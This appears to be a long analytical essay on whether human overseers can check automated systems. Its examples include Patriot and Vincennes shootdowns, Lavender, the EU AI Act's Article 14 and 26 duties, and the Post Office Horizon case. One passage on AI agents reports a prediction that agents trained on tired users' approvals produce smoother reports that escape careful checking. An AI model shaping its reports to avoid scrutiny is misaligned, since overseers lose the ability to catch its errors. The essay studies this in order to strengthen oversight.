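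AI's effect on skill seems to depend on how people use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

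These experiments mostly lasted hours, days or weeks, while learning a profession takes years. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists showed no significant loss of skill, but all had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so their results can't show what happens to a doctor who trains with AI from the first day. Rinta-Kahila predicts that the next generation of lawyers will lack basic skills for the same reason as programmers.

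### People who oversee AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves and ask a person to approve some of them. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users receive so many requests that they stop reading them closely, and because the agent does the work, they lose the knowledge needed to judge it.

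They also predict a feedback loop. Developers train agents partly on users' reactions, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. Training on those approvals could make the agents' reports even smoother, and so less likely to prompt a careful check.

This position paper does not measure how anyone's ability to oversee an agent changed over time. Some of the evidence it cites is programmers' own accounts of losing concentration. It also groups problems that may last for very different lengths of time, since a reviewer can recover from tiredness overnight but may need months to relearn a skill.

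Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise as it works. This is a good reason to think overseeing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it over time.

### Practice, simulators and planted errors

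The most obvious remedy is to keep people practising. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. Bajaj and Sakran want trainees to work through cases regularly without AI, and compare this to the US aviation regulator's advice that pilots regularly fly without autopilot.

The Polish study suggests a limit to this remedy. After the AI arrived, the doctors still performed 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without it. If the AI did cause their detection rate to fall, that unaided work did not prevent it. Practice may protect better against forgetting than against a lapse of attention. Practising without AI can also be worse for patients, since the inexperienced Norwegians found fewer polyps when they worked without it.

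Simulators avoid that drawback. According to Bainbridge, a simple simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommends also teaching general problem-solving strategies.

Organisations also need to test people without the machine, because work done with AI doesn't show who has the skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to entrants in two competitions that prohibit AI and supervise contestants in person. The results were consistent with the competitions admitting people who had used AI to support their practice and excluding those who had used it as a substitute for it.

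An organisation can also test reviewers by planting known errors in the machine's output, as Neely proposes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors should take a break, change tasks or retrain. However, Bainbridge warned against increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the aid added to their work. An organisation could reduce the risk of losing reviewers' trust by planting few errors and telling reviewers afterwards which ones it had planted.

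### Skills that people can let go

Some skills may not be worth preserving. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need that skill, because surgeons can now handle many of those complications without open surgery.

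In Chehade's example, better technology replaced a skill that surgeons had needed as a backup. A skill needed to check a machine is harder to give up. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that pathologists who leave routine bone marrow samples to AI may lose the trained eye needed to recognise its mistakes. A surgeon can often see that an operation is going wrong, but a pathologist without that trained eye may see nothing unusual about a misclassified cell.

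*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that people who lose technical skills could develop better judgement and character instead. Those qualities may help a pathologist decide when to be cautious, but the pathologist can't use them to identify the type of cell on a slide.

Bainbridge's advice on plant failures implies a stricter test for letting a skill lapse. If shutting a plant down is simple and cheap, the system can do it automatically and nobody needs the skill to save the plant. If a failure develops within seconds, people can't respond in time, so the automatic response has to be reliable. If engineers can't make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes that they should not build the plant.

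In colonoscopy, patients could still benefit overall even if doctors became somewhat worse without AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which AI increased detection whatever the doctor's skill. But a hospital that lets its doctors' unaided skill decline needs a plan for days when the AI is unavailable and another way to find the growths the AI misses. It should also stop counting a doctor's agreement with the AI as an independent check.

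## Weapon crews and meaningful human control

Air defence crews may have a minute or less to decide whether a computer has correctly identified an approaching object. They usually can't see the object, and people may die if the crew wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects the computer's answer.

The Patriot is a US Army system of radars, computers and launchers that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon.

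### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew saw a symbol on their radar screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight towards them. The system sent out an identification signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

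The computer classified objects by their flight path and by whether they answered an identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. Allied aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see who was flying where in the wider area.

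The British summary says that the crew launched the missile, but it does not name the firing mode. The crew's role fits the statement in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) that in some of the incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, in which a person has to confirm each launch.

The missile crew that shot down the Tornado had no clear evidence against the computer's answer, although critics have called their acceptance of it automation bias. The symbol and the missing reply both pointed to a missile. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (US Department of Defense, 2004) reports that the crew followed the rules for self-defence and that US investigators found no negligence. The crew lacked knowledge, because their training had taught them to recognise generic threats but not false alarms or the particular threats they might face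 from Iraq. If they had known that a friendly jet descending to a nearby base could look like a missile, they would have had a reason to hesitate. The British inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing.

### The F/A-18

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of how its crews had performed. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing, which gave people time for a second look.

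On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Near the expected target, the missile's seeker switched on and detected a US Navy F/A-18. The missile destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

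The officer had either forgotten or never known what his order would do in that mode. The Airbus crew near Strasbourg made a similar mistake about modes. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, because it thought there was enough evidence to abort. Hawley thinks this was hindsight bias and that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. However, NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that a military investigation found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The public summary gave no details, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

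NBC News also reports that two batteries had mistaken the jet for a missile. In *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, Ding (2024) explains that Patriot radars could produce false missile tracks when they were close together and following the same aircraft. If that happened here, both batteries made the same mistake for the same reason, so the second battery's agreement may have added very little confirmation.

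### How far the crews should have trusted the computer

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 flights by allied aircraft and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during the 30 days of the campaign. With so many friendly flights and so few missiles, even a very low error rate could make a large share of the system's missile reports false. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so 31% of its missile reports would have been false. At one flight in 1,000, the share would have been 82%.

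During the campaign, US Patriot units fired at nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft. The two aircraft represented about one in 20,000 flights but 18% of the engagements. A crew that judged the computer by how rarely it misidentified aircraft would have trusted its missile warnings far too much. The record for anti-radiation missiles was even worse. All nine real missiles were ballistic, and the only target that a Patriot crew engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, one of the two friendly aircraft.

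The Defense Science Board concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not these conditions, and recommended giving operators more control. More control would help only if operators could tell which warnings were false.

### Why a crew's approval may add nothing

Hawley traces the problem to the automatic mode's engagement logic, which came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where there are many more objects it could confuse. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, the official guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode. After the Patriot's apparent successes against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on that mode while cutting its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned against this in an unpublished paper in 1992. A technical specialist on the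 2003 investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Kahn and colleagues quote a later version that refers to a semi-automatic system. This sounds contradictory, because a semi-automatic system doesn't fire until somebody approves.

The earlier formula for useful review shows why the remark can still be true. Suppose a crew can't tell wrong classifications from right ones and has learned to trust the computer. It then rejects none of the wrong ones (d = 0) and none of the right ones (f = 0), so accuracy after review equals p, the machine's own accuracy. The crew's approval takes time but does not change which targets the system attacks.

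A crew can be qualified and still be inadequately trained. The British inquiry described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley reports that the Army's own board criticised the training for emphasising rote drills over critical thinking. Drills teach a crew what to do when a missile symbol appears, but not when to doubt it. Hawley argues that crews need several years of full-time work to become competent, and that the Army's personnel system moved people on too soon.

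The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly approve an engagement. It also began teaching trainees how to question the system's classifications. According to Hawley, similar errors still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. He has become unsure whether any training can be adequate because, like Bainbridge, he thinks people are bad at monitoring for rare problems. He still supports highly automatic operation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm operators who tried to approve each shot.

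Ding puts more of the blame on how the Army and its contractors developed the software. The identification system had often failed in exercises, yet nobody fixed it. Developers asked for soldiers' views so late that changing the basic design was no longer practical. This is compatible with Hawley's account, which also blames decisions that designers made years before the war. Better training might have made the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado more suspicious, but it could not have given them the identification code or the view of the airspace that they lacked.

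### Aegis and the Vincennes

Aegis, the US Navy's air defence system for ships, can also identify and fire at targets automatically while a person can still stop it. Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army and Navy used these similar systems. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default. The Navy favoured human judgement and had several qualified sailors help identify each radar contact, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues also cite a Navy training manual warning that identification equipment might malfunction, although it dates from 1991, three years after the Navy's own disaster.

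On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's recorded data with what the crew reported.

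| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude around the time of firing | About 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Vertical movement | Climbing | Descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | A code in a mode that civil aircraft use | A code associated with Iranian F-14s |

The mistaken identification began when an operator selected the airliner on his screen but his device for reading identification signals stayed set to the airport's distance for almost 90 seconds. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, and he attributed the signal to the airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor then checked the timetable but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and there was a time-zone change.

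About half a minute before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending, although his own display showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the reports on without looking at his own display, and later said that he "had no reason to doubt them". Another officer had stood up and suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but had under four minutes in total to deal with the aircraft while also directing a gun battle.

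The officers therefore deferred to a colleague instead of reading the accurate data. The investigators believed that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis. They suggested that the petty officer, under stress and convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, had unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit an attack. He may also have mistakenly read out the aircraft's shrinking distance as its altitude.

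Aegis made this mistake easier. Its large screens couldn't show altitude in real time, and the smaller displays showed altitude as a number but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. Ding reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued fiercely in the 1970s for a display of how fast altitude was changing. The investigation's reviewers recommended a similar improvement after the shootdown.

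Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, but the investigation contradicts this. Aegis recorded the aircraft's position, movement and signals, but people had to work out its type. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was no threat. His reasons included its course relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions and his knowledge of earlier flights. He had the kind of domain expertise that the Patriot crews lacked, although his task was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

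Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it was unlikely to have determined the decision, because so many other signs seemed hostile. The head of US Central Command thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

The Vincennes case shows that a doctrine of human judgement does not ensure that anyone checks the data. But one shootdown under the Navy's approach and two under the Army's can't show which was safer, because nobody has counted how often each approach led crews to the right decision in comparable conditions.

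### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Accidents like these are one reason to ask for more than a person at the controls. Meaningful human control requires that people have real, informed influence over a system's use of force, not just formal approval. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that requiring only an operator's involvement is too loose, because the operator may have too little information and time, and the way a machine presents its results may mislead them.

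Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a more exact account. They start from a theory of free will on which people are responsible for actions that come from a process that responds to reasons and that is their own. *Many roads lead to Rome*, a study of doctors' views on decision support, quotes their two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
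- **Tracing:** its actions must be traceable to a "proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person who designs or interacts with it.

The F/A-18 incident clearly failed the tracking condition, because the officer wanted to prepare without firing and the system responded to his order by launching. The Tornado incident failed it too, because the aircraft was friendly and following the published return procedure, but neither fact affected the classification.

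An operator who can't judge a classification does little to improve tracking, because they can't tell when the target is friendly or civilian, which is the relevant reason for holding fire. They can still contribute other information. For instance, if headquarters radios that friendly jets are about to land nearby, the operator can hold fire without understanding the classification software.

Tracking also requires someone to decide whose reasons count. Broader criteria for recognising missiles protect the battery's crew but put pilots at greater risk. An operator can't resolve that conflict in a minute, so designers and commanders have to resolve it beforehand.

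Tracing doesn't require the operator to understand the system if a designer or commander does. A weapon could therefore be under meaningful human control even if its crew lacked domain expertise, provided that someone responsible had established where its classifications were reliable and restricted its use to those conditions. Aviation authorities require pilots to follow TCAS for a similar reason.

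But the person who understands the system may be unable to affect the decision. Hawley understood the danger of the automatic mode in 1992 but could not get the Army to act. In the 1991 Gulf War, a timing error made Patriot tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Ding reports that specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long. A Patriot then failed to stop a missile that killed 28 US soldiers at Dhahran. Tracing can protect people only if those who understand a system can also restrict it, repair it or warn its operators.

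Meaningful human control requires both tracing and tracking, and having an expert in command guarantees only part of tracing. The Vincennes case meets the tracing condition better than the tracking condition. An experienced captain made the decision and accepted responsibility for defending his ship, but the ship and crew together failed to respond to the aircraft's climb.

### Target recommendations and Lavender

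Militaries also use decision support systems that recommend targets for a person to approve. The most disputed example is Lavender, an Israeli system that the journalist Yuval Abraham described in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war told him that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak had marked as many as 37,000. They said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although the army knew that around 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

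The Israeli military rejected this description. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently to check that an attack would be lawful.

If the officers' figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking all 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. The check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but it would miss nearly all the errors that matter, such as marking a male police officer, relative or neighbour whose phone use resembled a militant's.

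Such approvals may show that an army is misusing a system, rather than that its officers have automation bias. An officer who is required to check only the target's sex, and does so correctly, has followed the procedure. The fault lies with the commanders who decided that nobody needed to examine the rest of the evidence. In that case, warning officers about automation bias would do little good, but giving them more time, access to the intelligence and a duty to reject doubtful targets might help.

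The two explanations can overlap. Commanders might adopt a 20-second check because a few good results have led them to trust the system too much, and Kahn and colleagues argue that organisations can build automation bias into their rules and training. Or commanders might know the error rate and accept it in exchange for speed. The reported 10% figure suggests that the army had measured the errors, which favours the second explanation, but the figure comes from testimony that the military disputes.

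The Patriot crews' main excuse, lack of time, is also weaker here. A missile crew has about a minute before the missile arrives. Someone deciding whether to bomb a suspected militant at home can usually take longer, and a 20-second limit would come from the number of targets the army wants to approve. The operator may also lack the expertise to judge a score that combines many sources of data. Extra time would then help only if the operator could pass the file to an analyst who knew the language, the place and the intelligence behind the score.

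A score of this kind tracks how closely a person resembles known militants, but does not by itself track whether that person is a lawful target or whether an attack would kill too many civilians. The tracing condition might be easier to satisfy than the tracking condition, since the decision to accept a known error rate would lead back to identifiable commanders. That would help establish who was responsible, but would not make the approvals any better.

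### The negotiations in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention in those functions. A Patriot in automatic mode comes close to this description, but a system like Lavender does not meet it if a person approves each strike, even if the approval takes only a few seconds.

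In its report of September 2026, a UN group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be legally binding. In 2023 the group had recommended that states provide appropriate training and instructions for operators where necessary. That recommendation does not specify what an operator must be able to do, which was the weak point of Patriot training.

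The treaty's review conference ended in a compromise in the early hours of 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. The text uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

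The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome and called on states to honour a resolution to negotiate an instrument. In a UN committee the month before, 163 states had backed the resolution. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, warns that these weapons could weaken accountability for unlawful killings and urges governments to act before militaries come to depend on the weapons.

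Opponents of a new treaty can reply that the law already covers these weapons. International humanitarian law requires those who plan an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. A commander who uses a weapon without knowing what it will hit may break these rules whether or not the weapon is autonomous. A new treaty might also prohibit useful defences if its definitions were too broad. The Patriot's automatic mode contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception. The treaty would not bind the United States and Russia, two of the main military powers, if they refused to join.

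The existing rules specify what an attacker must achieve, but very little about what the operator must understand. A treaty could fill this gap by requiring, for example, that operators show in tests that they can recognise a system's typical errors, or that someone with that ability approves its use in each new setting. The requirement would also need to cover decision-support systems. Otherwise, a state could avoid it by adding a person who approves everything the system recommends.

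Hawley's experience is a reason to prefer detailed rules to vague ones. For about 20 years, US policy required "positive human control" over systems like the Patriot, but nobody clearly defined it. In practice, he writes, officials considered the requirement met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". A treaty that required meaningful human control without specifying the knowledge, time and authority it involves could be interpreted just as loosely.

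## What the law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act describes the overseer's role in far more detail than "positive human control" did, though it does not cover military systems. The Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Its oversight rules concern high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to sift job applications or courts use in administering justice. The Act calls the company that develops such a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

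### The abilities in Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
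- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

Providers must do this "as appropriate and proportionate", so the duty varies with the risk.

None of these requirements explicitly covers the ability to tell whether an output is right. A recruiter who knows nothing about engineering can correctly interpret a score as placing an applicant in the top fifth for an engineering job, without being able to tell whether the applicant is a good engineer. Monitoring for malfunctions comes closer to checking outputs, but even the physicians in the heart-sound experiment mostly failed to report that their AI had got worse.

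The law is unusual in naming automation bias, but making overseers aware of it may not help much. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training on AI and still followed its serious errors. The power to override a system also helps only if overseers know when to use it.

### Two people for every match

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

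The word "separately" is important. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If they err independently, only 4% of false matches will get past both. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at 20%. In practice it will probably fall in between, because a blurred picture can mislead both reviewers. The rule can also increase wrong rejections. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, together they will reject up to 19%.

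Reviewers of a face match can at least judge the evidence themselves by comparing two pictures. But EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### Whether competence means domain expertise

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers have their own duty to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The Act does not define competence, so the word could mean knowledge of the field or only familiarity with the system.

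There is a good case for the narrower reading. The abilities in Article 14 mostly concern the system itself, and one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) specifically mentions "AI literacy" as part of an overseer's competence. VDE, a German technology association, also explains competence by referring to Article 4, the Act's rule on AI literacy.

Before it changed in 2026, Article 4 of the AI Act required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they must now support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers to have the necessary competence, but an employer who measures competence by Article 4 now has a lower standard to meet.

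The broader reading relies on the word "necessary". Oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If only someone with medical training could notice that a system was sending seriously ill patients home, medical training would be necessary for that purpose.

The broader reading fits the purpose of the rules better, but the text does not clearly require it. A hospital that puts an administrator in charge of approving AI diagnoses could argue that it had complied with Article 26 by sending the administrator on a course about the software. Courts have not ruled on this because these duties do not apply yet.

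### Dates and guidance

The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the kind of system. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted amendments that postponed them, partly because technical standards and official guidance were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

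- **2 December 2027** for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that already come under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

The Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, explain which systems are high-risk but not how to oversee them. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026), the draft states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". A company therefore can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by having an employee approve every output.

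A European standard on human oversight, which the German standards body DIN published as a draft in August 2026, may offer more practical guidance. The contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a section on testing for automation bias, which would go further than making people aware of it. Its only heading on reviewers' competency is in the part on remote biometric identification.

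How regulators test compliance will determine whether an organisation has to prove that its overseers catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts using checklists with measuring how effective the oversight is. The hospital could satisfy a checklist by showing that its administrator has a training certificate and an override button, even though the administrator can't tell which diagnoses to override. Only a measurement would reveal this, such as showing the administrator 50 diagnoses of which ten are known to be wrong.

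### Oversight in practice

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a clearer position on expertise in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The paper argues that people can't understand or challenge some systems' decisions without expert knowledge. Its examples are systems that look for disease in MRI scans or score mortgage applicants, where oversight may be effective only if the operator knows radiology or finance. It also warns that operators who feel unqualified may defer to the system's apparent expertise. The paper doesn't interpret the law, so it supports the broader reading of Article 26 as good practice but not as a legal requirement.

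EDPS says that, besides expertise, operators need a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate decisions, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that suit their role. Poland's job centres lacked several of these. From 2014 to 2019 they used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

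Even qualified people may override a system for the wrong purpose. EDPS describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. They had domain expertise, but their employers had little reason to care about the errors they were supposed to correct.

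Auditors sometimes measure how often operators agree with the machine. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. This rate alone doesn't show whether the officers checked the recommendations, because officers who examined every case could agree with an accurate system as often as officers who deferred to it. Auditors would also need to know whether the officers were right in the 5% of cases where they disagreed, and how many of the system's errors they missed in the other 95%.

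Airport security tests screeners more directly. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage, then immediately shows screeners whether they found the threat. This resembles the planted errors that Neely proposes, and it also gives screeners practice at finding things they rarely see.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people are generally unable to do what such policies expect of them. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's output and to decide when to override it.

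He then argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. A government can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable by pointing to the official who checks its decisions, even though nobody has fixed the flaw. This also lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility. EDPS makes a similar point about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments and sometimes suggested unsafe or incorrect ones. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

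Green proposes making institutions, instead of individual operators, the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review this case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Requiring approval in advance would help with the problem of expertise, because specialists could test a system once, with plenty of time, so thousands of operators wouldn't have to judge it case by case. It would also make the agency that wants the system responsible for proving that oversight is effective. But members of the public who review the agency's case may be no better at assessing the evidence than the operators were at assessing the outputs, so they would need advice from independent experts. Approval in advance also can't deal with faults that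 appear only after years of use.

A defender of the AI Act can reply that it relies on overseers less than Green's argument suggests. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to address the risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy, data and risk management. Under the draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system from those requirements, so companies do not gain one of the benefits Green worries about. His objection is strongest where a regulator accepts the reviewer's presence as proof of safety, as would happen under a checklist approach to Article 14.

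### Who takes the blame

Oversight can also harm the overseer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over what happened. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

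In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone, and that Uber had not done enough to make sure its safety drivers were supervising the car. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She was plainly at fault, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge warned about.

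People who can't check a machine are especially exposed to blame for its errors. If an administrator approves a wrong diagnosis, the hospital's records will show that the administrator accepted it by name, but may not show that they had no way of knowing it was wrong. The EDPS recommends asking why the arrangement let the error through, instead of why the operator didn't stop it.

People affected by a decision still need a responsible person who can hear their side and change the outcome. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many approved them without a proper review because managers had set volume targets. An official with time and authority could have checked a claimant's payslips and cancelled a false debt without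 understanding the matching software.

Non-experts are also better suited to hearing appeals than to reviewing every decision, because people are more likely to challenge wrong decisions than right ones. Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time in challenged cases. The non-expert in the earlier hypothetical example, who lowers accuracy by reviewing every output, would raise it from 60% to 63% in the challenged cases. They would probably do better still if the person appealing brought new evidence.

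Appeals depend on people knowing that a machine was involved. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that the system is being used. Appeals also fail if the only evidence that could prove the machine wrong is inside the machine, as happened to hundreds of people who ran British post offices.

### The Post Office Horizon case

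Sub-postmasters run local Post Office branches in the UK, usually as self-employed people. From around 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon could make a branch appear to be short of money. The sub-postmasters knew how to run a branch and balance a till. Their problem was mainly one of access, because they could see the shortfall on the screen but not the software error that had produced it.

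More than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts the number of convictions in the previous 11 years at 90. The rate rose from about eight a year to more than 50. Either Horizon was exposing previously unnoticed thefts, or it was reporting shortfalls that did not exist. No single sub-postmaster could have seen this rise, but the Post Office had the figures for every branch.

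A system that is almost always right can still produce weak evidence of theft. Suppose that in one year thefts occur at 20 of 10,000 branches, and software errors create false shortfalls at ten others. The software has created no false shortfall at 99.9% of branches, but a third of the shortfalls it reports are false. The Patriot's missile warnings in Iraq had the same weakness.

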